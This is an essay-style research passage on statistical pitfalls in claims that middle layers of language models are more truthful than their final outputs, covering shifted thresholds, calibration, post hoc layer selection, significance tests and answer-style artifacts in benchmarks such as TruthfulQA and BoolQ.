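Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, showed how much answer length can affect TruthfulQA scores, using only the final layer. They shifted all the logits to make them positive, added 20 to each, and summed them without applying the softmax, so every extra token raised an answer's total by at least 20. MC1 rose in all seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including from 25.1 to 34.4 percent in OLMo 7B, but fell in all three models with 70 billion or more. They found the problem while checking DoLa, a decoding method that contrasts layers, because its published scores had also been computed without the softmax. On this benchmark, a gain of several points can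 come from favouring long answers, without any better information about the facts.

### A shifted threshold

For a yes/no question, candidate scoring gives the answer "yes" when the margin (the "yes" score minus the "no" score) is above zero. This works well only if zero separates the margins of true items from those of false ones.

Suppose that at a middle layer the margins of true items are centred at +1 and those of false items at −1, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. About 84 percent of the items fall on the correct side of zero. The later layers then add 2 to every margin and do nothing else:

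| | Centres of the margins | True items right | False items right | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | +1 and −1 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |
| Final layer | +3 and +1 | 99.9% | 16% | 58% | 0.92 |

The middle layer looks 26 points more truthful, although both layers separate true from false equally well. The AUC doesn't change, because it depends only on how often a true item's margin $m_{\text{true}}$ exceeds a false item's margin $m_{\text{false}}$, and a constant $c$ added to both cancels out:

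$$P(m_{\text{true}} + c > m_{\text{false}} + c) = P(m_{\text{true}} > m_{\text{false}})$$

A shift like this can come from the lens, as with the one that favoured "positive", or from the model itself. Moving the threshold from 0 to 2 brings the final layer's accuracy back to 84 percent.

Halawi and colleagues handled such shifts with median calibration, which counts an answer as chosen when its probability is higher than its own median over the dataset. If a model gives "True" a median probability of 70 percent, an item with 65 percent doesn't count as "True", even though "True" is the likelier of the two answers. This is useful for one of their datasets, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, because the model tended to give "True" the higher probability for items of both classes.

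With $k$ possible labels, the threshold is the $(k-1)/k$ quantile instead of the median. For a question with four possible topics, the correct topic's probability must be in the top quarter of its values across the dataset. The rule applies to each label separately, so if the probabilities are computed over the whole vocabulary, an item can pass the test for two labels or for none.

Median calibration assumes that the classes are equally common. Suppose 80 of 100 items are true and a layer ranks every true item above every false one. The median still splits the items in half, so 30 true items are labeled false and accuracy is 70 percent. Always answering "true" would score 80 percent. Halawi and colleagues tried to avoid this by sampling labels with equal probability.

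"Overthinking the Truth" calibrated every layer in the same way, including the last, so a constant shift of all margins can't explain why GPT-J's layer 16 beat its final output by ten points on prompts with wrong labels. Without calibration, the results for early layers were noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline, but the paper still found overthinking on most datasets.

Calibration uses the other questions in the dataset, so the calibrated score of the final layer isn't the accuracy a user would see. Calibration also doesn't remove every effect of the format. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats on one set of film reviews, all with wrong examples and median calibration. Accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten of them. Four showed no such pattern, and one gave poor results even when the examples were right.

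### A model that always answers yes

Villuri and colleagues found a much larger shift than the one in the invented example. They asked models whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. The questions used 30 logical structures, each with 20 subjects, and half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by one change in meaning, such as a negation or a swap of two parts of the sentence.

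Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent. It still always answered YES when the order of the two options in the prompt was reversed. Linear probes trained on the model's hidden states had an AUC of 0.96 at layer 18, with each probe tested on a logical structure that was absent from its training data.

The model's output also contained this information, even though the result looks like hidden knowledge. Without any training, the output margin between YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. Valid conclusions usually had higher margins, but every margin was above the threshold of zero, so every answer counted as YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold, compared with 1.4 in the invented example.

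To correct the answers, they fitted a single threshold to the output margin on 29 structures and applied it to the one left out, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50 to 81 percent. Setting the threshold at the median worked equally well and needed no labelled answers, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt instead moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of zero and raised accuracy to 81.9 percent, while the ranking of the questions stayed similar.

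To test how general this was, they varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models from three families. Across the 90 configurations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy fell as the offset grew (Spearman correlation −0.93). Beyond about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance however good the ranking was. Each model's AUC varied much less than its accuracy, so the prompts mostly moved the threshold and had less effect on how well the margin separated valid from invalid conclusions.

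The problem was much smaller in the larger Qwen3 models:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy comparing only YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the best probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 at 0.6B to 0.008 at 8B. At 4B and 8B the threshold was already well placed when only YES and NO counted, so fitting it made almost no difference. Training the models to please users doesn't seem to cause the offset, because the 0.6B model already had one of 2.6 standard deviations before instruction tuning.

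These results don't show that a middle layer gives better answers than the output. Villuri and colleagues' only layer-by-layer result is the AUC of probes, which was at most 0.60 up to layer 4 and levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 by layer 16. They report the margin between YES and NO only for the final output. A logit lens at layer 18 might have a well-placed threshold and look far more truthful than the model's output, or it might also answer YES every time. Someone would have to measure the margin at each layer to find out.

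### When the threshold is not the problem

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might be no better than chance:

- **Miscalibrated:** the output margin ranks the items well, but nearly all margins are on one side of the threshold. One fitted number can repair the answers.
- **Misaligned:** a probe finds the right answer in the hidden states, but the output margin doesn't separate true from false. Moving the threshold won't help. They also call this concealment, but it says nothing about whether a model intends to deceive.
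- **Absent:** neither the margin nor a linear probe finds much. There is then no sign of an answer to recover.

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, with a smaller misaligned part that the probe could detect but the margin couldn't. Some of this misalignment remained in larger models. On the 82 questions that the 4B model answered wrongly, a probe recovered the right answer 63.4 percent of the time.

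One weakness of the logic questions is that invalid conclusions are often less plausible in themselves. A probe reached an AUC of 0.82 when the model saw only the conclusion. Villuri and colleagues therefore added a maze task, in which an ant makes a series of moves on a grid and the model has to check a proposed final position. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the proposed position alone did not indicate whether it was correct.

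Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which fits the absent case. On paths of two or three steps, the margin had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70. The control shows that probes don't find a hidden answer everywhere. But the gap of about 0.12 on short paths is larger than any gap found on the logic questions, so the output margin may miss more on other tasks.

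A shifted threshold also can't explain cases where the margin ranks valid and invalid conclusions in reverse. When the 4B model had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The margin separated the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong direction, which no threshold can correct. A shifted threshold also doesn't explain why written reasoning brought Qwen3-0.6B to 90 percent, well above the 81 percent it reached with a fitted threshold. The evidence comes from artificial questions in English and models of at most eight billion parameters.

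### Weaknesses of the TruthfulQA options

Even with a well-placed threshold, a layer can score well on a multiple-choice test because of how the answers are written. One TruthfulQA question asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about. Two of its four options, smoking weed and smoking marijuana, mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer. The decision tree that TurnTrout described exploits patterns like this.

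A model can use such a trick only if it sees all the options together. The original method scores each answer separately, but Evans and colleagues note that showing models the whole list has become common. They compared models on the old version and the new one, which has only two options, and nearly all did better with two. They take this as a sign that the models weren't exploiting the longer list, but the evidence is fairly weak because guessing is also easier with two options.

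Scoring each answer separately doesn't solve the problem, because true and false answers also differ in style. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers in the new version, including their length, hedging and number of negations. Without access to the questions, it distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.715. Without the count of negations, its accuracy dropped to 62.5 percent. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the answer pairs alone, and it picked the true answer 83 percent of the time. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, the same method reached 39 percent.

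Both classifiers learned these patterns from labelled answers. An ordinary model needn't use them, but one of its layers could still benefit from them by accident. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25 percent of the true answers open with a negation, against 6 percent of the false ones. Suppose a layer always ranks an answer that opens with a negation above one that doesn't, and otherwise picks at random. It would be right about 60 percent of the time if the openings of the two answers in a pair were independent. A middle layer with a general bias towards "No" could therefore beat the final layer without having better information. Namjoo and colleagues point out that part of this pattern is legitimate, because "no" is often the right response to a question about a misconception.

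They also released a subset of 476 pairs on which their classifier does little better than chance (AUC 0.528). Fourteen models rank in much the same order on this subset as on the full set. BoolQ had almost no detectable pattern of this kind to begin with (AUC 0.525), so it is a safer test in this respect.

Two further details complicate comparisons on the original questions. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for prompts without worked examples, but Da Silva and colleagues, following common practice, put six worked examples before every question. According to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), an MC1 question can have between 2 and 13 options, and guessing gets 22.6 percent right. The options are sentences that differ from question to question, so there is no fixed set of labels whose medians one could use for calibration.

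### Comparing layers fairly

A fair comparison uses the same candidates, length rule and calibration method at every layer, including the last. If only the middle layer has a fitted threshold, its advantage may disappear once the final output has one too. Researchers should fit the threshold on questions outside the scored set and refit it when the prompt changes. In Villuri and colleagues' test, thresholds carried over well to new logical structures, but they gave only 63 to 75 percent accuracy when carried between phrasings with very different offsets.

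Comparisons should report AUC alongside accuracy. If a middle layer is more accurate than the final output but has the same AUC, its threshold is better placed but its ranking is no better. If its AUC is also higher, the later layers have made the ranking worse, as far as the lens can show. For multiple-choice questions, the corresponding check is whether the advantage remains when the options are reordered and the true and false answers have a similar style.

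Two layers can also get the same score while making different mistakes. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) compares layers of models that answer questions about images, after centring the margins. The models answered early on the 90 percent of questions with the largest margins, and on those questions, stopping at layer 18 gave the same accuracy as running the full model. But where the image conflicted with other information, the earlier layer's answer matched the image more often than the final answer did.

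## How choosing the best layer afterwards inflates the result

A model with 32 layers has 31 intermediate readouts and one final output. Suppose someone scores all of them by the same rule on the same questions, then reports the intermediate layer that scored highest. Part of that layer's score is probably luck on those particular questions, because it was chosen as the best of 31. The final output has no such advantage, since it wasn't chosen for its score. Picking a layer this way is called post hoc layer selection, and it can produce a gap in scores between layers that are equally accurate.

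### The best of ten equal layers

Take the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and a middle layer that is exactly as accurate as the final output in the long run. Suppose the two differ in correctness on 20 percent of the questions, or about 163. On each of these, the layer and the final output are equally likely to be the one that is right. If a share $d$ of $N$ questions differ in this way, the standard error of the accuracy gap is

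$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20}{817}} \approx 0.016$$

or about 1.6 points. A layer picked in advance would show a gap of zero on average, and about two thirds of the time the gap would be within 1.6 points of zero.

Now compare ten such layers with the final output and keep the best. If the ten gaps are normally distributed with the same standard error, and every pair of them has correlation $\rho$, the expected best gap is

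$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best gap}] = \sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the expected largest value among $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws it is about 1.54. Ten independent comparisons should therefore show a best gap of +2.4 points with no true difference at all. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is +1.7 points.

Some correlation is unavoidable because all ten comparisons share the same final output. If the final output scores low by chance on these questions, every layer looks better by comparison. This alone would make the correlation 0.5 if chance variation in the scores of the layers and the final output were independent and equally large. Neighbouring layers also tend to make the same mistakes, which raises the correlation further and reduces the inflation. The normal distribution is a good approximation with 163 differing questions. Equal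 correlation between all pairs is a cruder assumption, since adjacent layers are more alike than distant ones.

The same formula gives the expected best gap, in points, for other sizes of test, again with 20 percent of questions differing, a correlation of 0.5 and no true difference:

| Questions | Standard error | Best of 10 layers | Best of 30 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | +4.9 | +6.5 |
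| 817 | 1.6 | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.6 |

Tripling the number of layers increases the inflation by about a third, while cutting the test from 817 questions to 100 nearly triples it. A reported gain of two points from the best layer on TruthfulQA is roughly what luck would produce. A gain of ten points, like the one in GPT-J with wrongly labelled examples, would be more than six standard errors on a test of that size, so luck in picking the layer couldn't explain it.

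Choosing the best layer afterwards can only favor the middle layers, so if the best of 30 still fails to beat the final output, that negative result is stronger than it would be if the layer had been chosen in advance.

### Counting a question as known if any layer gets it right

A much larger inflation comes from letting the layer vary from question to question. Under this rule, a question counts as known if at least one layer answers it correctly. With $k$ independent guesses that are each right with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

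$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At least one of five independent random guesses is correct 76 percent of the time on a four-option question and 97 percent of the time on a yes/no question. Layers are far from independent, so the effect is smaller in practice, but adding layers can never reduce the number of questions that at least one layer answers correctly. Giving the full model five tries per question would also raise its score.

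The term "overthinking" comes from a count of this kind. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) froze four trained image networks and attached six small classifiers, or exits, to each at points from roughly 15 to 90 percent of the way through the computation. By their definition, a network overthinks an image if any exit classifies it correctly, and the overthinking is destructive if the final output is wrong.

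One of the networks, VGG-16, sorted images into 200 classes with an accuracy of 59 percent. Counting an image as correct if any exit or the final output was right raised the score to 75 percent. So at least one exit was right on about two fifths of the images that the final output got wrong. Across all the experiments, an earlier exit gave the right answer in up to 50 percent of the cases where the final output was wrong.

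But no single exit came close to 75 percent:

| Network | Final output | Best single exit |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6% | 59.3% |
| ResNet-56 | 53.9% | 50.1% |
| Wide ResNet | 60.3% | 54.6% |
| MobileNet | 59.3% | 58.3% |

The 16-point gain in VGG-16 fell to 0.7 points when the same exit was used for every question, and in the other three networks the final output beat every exit. In all four, the best exit was the last one before the output. When the researchers trained the networks from scratch with their exits, the best exit beat the original network in every case, but this training also changed the networks.

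The 16 points probably arise because the network scores a few plausible classes about equally and different exits pick different ones. Random guessing can't explain them, because six random guesses among 200 classes would include the right one only 3 percent of the time. The any-exit count also leaves out the cases where the later layers helped. Only the final output was right on 4 percent of the 10,000 images, while only the first exit was right on 0.46 percent.

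Gaining the full 16 points would require knowing which exit to trust for each image. Kaya and colleagues point out that this would take a perfect way of telling right answers from wrong ones, and they tried a practical substitute, stopping at the first sufficiently confident exit. This raised VGG-16's accuracy to 60.4 percent at best. Correct early answers that the network later changed to wrong ones had an average confidence of only about 0.3, against 0.6 for other correct answers, so the rule usually skipped them.

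The same paper also reports a gap that selection can't explain. An attacker had trained a version of VGG-16 to output "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of the image. On such images, the fourth exit was right 87 percent of the time, the fifth 76, the sixth 38 and the final output 12. One fixed exit beats the output by 75 points, and accuracy falls steadily over the last layers. As with wrongly labelled examples in a prompt, something in the input leads the model to a wrong answer, and the effect appears in the late layers.

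### How large the inflation is in practice

One can measure the inflation by picking the layer twice, once on the test data and once on separate validation data, and comparing the two test scores. Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, did this for six networks that process EEG, the electrical signals that scalp electrodes pick up from the brain. The statistical problem is the same for language models read by a lens, but the numbers can't simply be carried over to them, because the EEG networks process a different kind of data and are read by probes.

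Researchers trained a probe at every stage of each network, and of a copy with random weights, on three datasets. This gave 36 comparisons between the best stage and the output stage. Choosing the best stage on validation data instead of test data lowered its score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In 9 of the 36 comparisons, an apparent win for an intermediate stage became a loss of more than 0.01. For one model, the stage chosen on test data beat the output by 0.006, while the stage chosen on validation data was 0.139 worse than the output.

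In 11 comparisons, the intermediate stage still scored more than 0.01 higher. The largest remaining gap was 0.202, for the researchers' own model on a test of imagined movements. A copy of that model with random weights had a gap of 0.183, so most of the advantage came from the architecture rather than training.

The results also fit the prediction that inflation is largest on small test sets. Averaging the published figures by dataset gives an inflation of 0.075 on the one with 159 test recordings, 0.016 on the one with 1,152 and 0.011 on the one with 2,600. But the smallest dataset also had only 157 validation recordings, so the stage chosen on them may have been a poor one, which would add to the effect of luck on the test data. The drop of 0.034 combines the two effects and probably overstates the luck in the original peak.

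Inflation was much smaller in a study of language models. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, trained probes to recover facts about spelling, such as the last letter of a word, from the hidden states of 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used about 800 examples per task and 12 layers per model. Choosing the best layer afterwards gave scores only 0.001 to 0.019 higher, depending on the task, than choosing the layer on separate data. They had decided in advance to restate their earlier results if this difference passed 0.03 and rose with model depth, but it did neither.

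The formula helps explain why the two studies differ. Inflation is large when questions are few, layers are many and accuracy jumps up and down between neighbouring layers. When accuracy changes smoothly, neighbouring layers mostly make the same mistakes, so choosing among 30 layers may inflate the result no more than choosing among a handful of independent ones. Selection also adds little if one layer is truly far more accurate than the rest, because that layer would score highest on almost any set of questions.

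*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives an example of flat curves. Across three models and three concepts, one of them truthfulness, the best layer's AUC was at most 0.006 higher than that of the layer used in the main analysis. The paper also warns that its 2,938 held-out TruthfulQA answers cover only about 420 questions, with about seven answers each. Answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so treating them as independent makes the margin of error too small.

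### The best layer changes with the data

If a model's answers really were most accurate at one particular layer, that layer should come out best on different samples of questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *HalluTracer*. They trained a probe at every layer of six language models to tell true statements from false ones, on three datasets. For each of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, they split the data into five parts and picked the layer with the clearest separation five times, leaving out a different part each time.

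The chosen layer changed at least once in 14 of the 18 cases. For Qwen2.5-7B on the HELM dataset, the chosen layer was different in each of the five rounds, even though any two rounds shared three quarters of their training data. The choice also differed between datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, the most frequent choice was layer 28 on one dataset, layer 21 on another and layer 13 on the third.

The choice of best layer can be unstable without inflating the score. When many layers are about equally good, tiny differences decide which one scores highest, and it matters little which one is chosen. But the instability undermines any claim that a specific layer is the truthful one. Guo and colleagues averaged the probe scores of all layers instead of choosing one, and the average beat the selected layer in all 18 cases, by 0.55 to 5.15 AUC points. They were comparing probes with each other, so the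 result doesn't show whether either method would beat the model's own answers.

The choice of layer can also affect a study's main conclusion. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect questions that can't be answered from the information given, using the layer that worked best on average over four datasets. Adding two more datasets changed the best layer in three of six models, in one case from layer 20 to layer 29. At the original layers, probes trained on mathematics problems and tested on reading passages, or the reverse, had AUCs of 0.66 to 0.94. At the new layers, the range on those same datasets was 0.38 to 0.94, so some probes that had worked at the original layer did worse than guessing at the new one.

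### Fixing the layer in advance

The simplest remedy is to choose one layer before looking at the results, such as the layer two thirds of the way through or the one that did best in an earlier study. This leaves only one comparison, so no correction is needed. *Excess Separability* (2026), a method for detecting whether a model saw test questions in training, applies the same principle by testing a single number that it defines beforehand. The drawback is that the chosen layer may not be the best one.

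A rule written in advance is more convincing if others can check when it was written. Kamiński and colleagues recorded their decision rules in version control with timestamps. They acknowledge that they kept this record themselves rather than through a third party, that several runs came within minutes of their rules, and that they amended one rule before the run it applied to.

### Choosing the layer on other questions

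If no good guess is available, the data can choose the layer, as long as other data provide the score. Nested cross-validation does this without giving up any questions for good:

1. Split the questions into five parts, keeping all answers to the same question together.
2. Set one part aside. Split the other four again, fit any probes or thresholds on some of these questions, and score every layer on the rest. Pick the layer with the best average.
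3. Refit that layer's probe or threshold on all four parts, and score the layer and the final output on the part set aside.
4. Repeat for the other four parts and average the five gaps.

The second split makes the procedure nested. For a plain logit lens, which needs no fitting, step 2 only requires scoring each layer on the four parts. The result is the accuracy to expect from picking a layer this way. The five rounds may well pick different layers.

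Without the inner split, some information leaks. Acharya and colleagues divided their words into three parts and chose the layer for the first part using each layer's scores on the second and third. But the probe scored on the second part had been trained on the first and third, so the first part slightly influenced the choice of its own layer. They acknowledge this, and the small inflation they measured suggests that the leak had little effect. Villuri and colleagues used nested selection to choose their probes' layer.

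Simpler versions of the same idea are common. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses among 32 layers by cross-validation within its training data, so the choice can't bias the scores on its separate evaluation sets. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) repeats its experiment with three random seeds. It chooses the layer on two seeds and scores it on the third, rotating which seed is held out. The decoding method DoLa chooses its range of layers on validation data.

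A fair comparison requires choosing settings as carefully for the final output as for the probe. In the introspection experiment, the task was to locate a vector that the researchers had injected into a model's hidden states. At one common setting, a probe was right 83.1 percent of the time and the model's own answer only 37.7 percent. When the researchers chose the injection setting to suit the model's answer, the model's accuracy reached 89.6 percent. Tuning only the probe's side would have produced a reported gap of 45 points that depends heavily on the setting.

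### Testing whether the gap could be luck

Because the layer and the final output answer the same questions, the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test ignores the questions on which both are right or both are wrong. If the layer corrects $r$ answers and spoils $s$, with $r > s$, the test asks how often $r + s$ tosses of a fair coin would come out at least as unequal:

$$p = 2 \sum_{i=r}^{r+s} \binom{r+s}{i} \, 2^{-(r+s)}$$

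Suppose that, on the 817 questions, a layer corrects 96 wrong answers and makes 68 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 3.4 points, with $p$ about 0.035. That would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 if the layer had been chosen in advance, but it is weak evidence if the layer is the best of ten, because ten independent tests at that threshold produce at least one false positive 40 percent of the time.

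The Bonferroni correction multiplies $p$ by the number of layers tried, or equivalently divides the significance threshold by that number. In this example, $p$ becomes 0.35, so the gap is no longer significant. A strong result remains significant after the correction. Kamiński and colleagues applied it to their weakest main result, an AUC of 0.686 on 423 conversations. With up to 49 layers to choose from, the threshold fell to about 0.001, but $p$ was about $2 \times 10^{-13}$. However, that test compared the probe with guessing. Showing that a layer is more truthful than the final output requires the paired comparison between the two.

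Bonferroni is too strict when neighbouring layers behave alike, since it treats 30 similar layers as 30 separate chances. A permutation test on the maximum takes the similarity into account:

1. For each question and each layer, write down +1 if only the layer is right, −1 if only the final output is right, and 0 otherwise.
2. Compute each layer's average gap, divide it by its standard error, and note the largest value.
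3. Toss a coin for each question. On heads, reverse the signs of that question's entries at all layers at once.
4. Recompute the largest value, and repeat steps 3 and 4 from the original table 10,000 times.
5. Count how often the largest value from the shuffled data is at least as high as the original one. That share is the $p$ value for the best layer.

Reversing a sign is the same as swapping the labels "layer" and "final output" for that question, as *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) notes for its comparisons between pairs of layers. Using the same coin toss for every layer preserves the correlations between layers. An early layer that answers almost at random differs from the final output on many more questions, so its results vary more by chance. Dividing by the standard error prevents this variation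 from setting the threshold for all the other layers.

The layer with the biggest gap doesn't always pass such a test. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) applies it to 32 layers in a study of how a language model represents demographic identity. In three comparisons, the layer with the largest raw effect failed, while a layer with a smaller but steadier effect passed. In one of them, effects of 0.0030 at layer 7 and 0.0026 at layer 10 failed, and an effect of 0.0010 at layer 1 passed. The paper considers it a more serious problem than the choice among layers that its 240 items fall into only 12 groups. When items are grouped, the coin toss should apply to the whole group.

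A milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false findings among all the layers that pass. It is better suited to identifying a set of layers than to supporting a claim about a single best layer. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) combines it with a stricter requirement that the effect appear at the same depth and in the same direction in all four models tested.

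Corrections have to cover everything the researcher tried. Reading ten layers with three lenses and scoring the results by two rules makes 60 comparisons. If these were independent and there were no true differences, the best would still have an expected gain of 3.6 points on the 817 questions.

### Trying the layer on a second dataset

Testing on held-out questions from the same dataset guards against choosing a layer that scored well by chance, but those questions share the dataset's patterns. For example, a layer that scores higher because TruthfulQA's true answers contain negations will have that advantage on both the validation and test questions, and only a dataset without that pattern would reveal the problem.

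*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) shows how validation can go wrong in this way. For two of the probes it tested on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B, the standard validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5. The probes at those layers were weak or close to chance on most of the other evaluations. The researchers kept these probes as controls, and for their main results used layers 22 and 36, which they had chosen with a set of role-play examples. Even the probes at layers 22 and 36 did well on some evaluations and badly on others.

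An intermediate readout can be checked the same way, by choosing the layer on one question set, such as BoolQ, and comparing it with the final output on another, such as MMLU, without further adjustment. The two sets should contain the same kind of prompt, because a layer chosen on prompts with wrong examples might still do worse than the final output on ordinary questions, as GPT-J's layer 16 did when the examples were right.

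## How large the gap is on ordinary questions

When nothing in the prompt is misleading, the best middle layer and the final output usually score about the same. The clearest comparison, *SimLens* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), covers three models on two question sets. Five of the six gaps were half a point or less, and the sixth was nearly nine points.

### Finishing the computation with two tokens

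Ma and colleagues also introduced a new way to read an answer early. A lens replaces the remaining layers with a simple formula. SimLens runs those layers, but on only two tokens: the marker that opens the text and the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. After layer $l$ it discards the hidden states of all the other tokens and computes

$$[h_s^L,\; h_a^L] = T_{l+1:L}\big([h_s^l,\; h_a^l]\big)$$

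where $h_s$ and $h_a$ are the hidden states of the first and last tokens and $T_{l+1:L}$ stands for all the layers after $l$. The model's own unembedding then turns $h_a^L$ into an answer, so the method needs no training.

Suppose a multiple-choice question ends in "Answer:" and SimLens starts after layer 18. The later layers can still transform the last token's representation, but they can no longer attend to the question or the options. If the answer is right, the last token's representation already contained the necessary information at layer 18.

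In LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, this point comes about halfway through. On ARC, accuracy with SimLens was 24.3 percent at layer 12, which is no better than guessing, 65.5 percent at layer 16 and 70.3 percent at layer 20. It then stayed between 70.3 and 70.6 percent through layer 31. Accuracy with the logit lens didn't begin to rise until layer 21 and stayed below that of SimLens until layer 28.

The flat stretch after layer 20 doesn't show that the late layers are harmless, because a SimLens reading from layer 20 still passes through all the later layers. If one of those layers tends to turn right answers into wrong ones, it will do so in the SimLens reading too. SimLens avoids only the errors that come from late layers attending to the prompt. Testing whether the late layers make answers worse requires comparing the final output with a lens that skips them.

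### The best layer against the full model

Ma and colleagues made that comparison for three newer models, counting only the scores of the allowed answers:

| Model | Questions | Full model | Best logit-lens layer | Gap | Best SimLens layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ARC | 83.5% | 83.9% (layer 31) | +0.4 | 82.8% (layer 26) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BoolQ | 63.0% | 71.9% (layer 29) | +8.9 | 72.1% (layer 18) |
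| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC | 92.8% | 92.8% (layer 28) | 0.0 | 92.9% (layer 27) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BoolQ | 85.9% | 86.3% (layer 27) | +0.4 | 86.9% (layer 28) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ARC | 90.8% | 90.3% (layer 35) | −0.5 | 90.9% (layer 31) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | BoolQ | 83.7% | 83.5% (layer 34) | −0.2 | 84.2% (layer 28) |

In the five cases other than Llama-3.1-8B on BoolQ, the gaps between the logit lens and the full model average almost exactly zero. The best layer in each of these cases was also close to the output, with at most two layers after it (Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, Qwen2.5-7B has 28 and Qwen2.5-3B has 36). For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC, the best layer appears to be the last one, so the gap there would have to be zero.

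Ma and colleagues seem to have chosen the best layers from the same accuracy curves they report, and they describe no separate data for choosing them. This favours the middle layers, so a layer chosen in advance would probably do slightly worse than the table suggests. They also don't say how many questions each score is based on, but gaps of 0.4 points could easily be chance even with several thousand questions.

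If the table's layers are numbered from 1, as in the paper's equations, layer 28 is the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. SimLens should then match the full model's 85.9 percent on BoolQ, but it scores 86.9. Small differences in how the researchers computed the columns may therefore matter as much as the gaps between them.

Ma and colleagues had also fine-tuned all of these models on the question sets with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. This kind of fine-tuning normally rewards correct answers only at the final output, so it may have helped the output more than the middle layers, and the gaps could be different without it.

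### The nine-point exception

Llama-3.1-8B's final score on BoolQ, 63.0 percent, is suspiciously low. About 62 percent of BoolQ's questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would do almost as well. The much older LLaMA-7B, with the same kind of fine-tuning, reached 84.9 percent with SimLens at layer 16.

A threshold offset would explain a score so close to the share of the more common answer. Suppose the margins are normally distributed, and the mean for "yes" questions is 1.1 standard deviations above the mean for "no" questions. If the threshold at layer 29 is 0.2 standard deviations below the "no" mean, accuracy is 72.0 percent. If the last three layers then raise every margin by 1.7 standard deviations, accuracy falls to 63.0 percent, while the AUC stays at 0.78. This matches the reported drop almost exactly, with no loss of information about the answers.

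That doesn't prove an offset was the cause, because the late layers could also have made the ranking worse. Even the best layer was about 12 points below the final output of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, so the fine-tuning may have gone badly for this model. The AUC at layers 29 and 32, or just the number of times the model answered "yes", would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why some middle layers score zero

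In another of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, the middle layers look terrible. They compared SimLens with the logit lens at whichever layer suited SimLens best:

| Model | Questions | Layer | Logit lens | SimLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | ARC | 24 | 20.4% | 70.6% |
| LLaMA-7B | BoolQ | 16 | 0.0% | 84.9% |
| LLaMA-7B | HeadQA | 19 | 16.9% | 43.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | ARC | 26 | 72.9% | 75.4% |
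| Vicuna-7B | BoolQ | 21 | 10.1% | 84.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | HeadQA | 20 | 30.6% | 51.2% |

HeadQA consists of healthcare exam questions. Ignorance alone can't explain a score of 0.0 percent on yes/no questions, because random guessing would get about half of them right. Here the researchers used the strict rule, which counts only the top token over the whole vocabulary. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which tests language models as fake-news detectors, also finds that the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word rather than an answer letter.

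On average, SimLens beat the logit lens by 43.2 points in this comparison. With the three newer models, where only the allowed answers counted and each method was scored at its own best layer, the difference was between −1.1 and +0.7 points. The 43-point gap therefore mostly reflects how early each method can produce an answer in the right form, and it is weak evidence about whether a middle layer is more accurate than the output.

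A learned correction doesn't always solve the problem. A tuned lens trained on ARC reached 70.6 percent accuracy on ARC but at most 52.6 percent on BoolQ, which is lower than always answering "yes" would have scored.

### Layer by layer on harder questions

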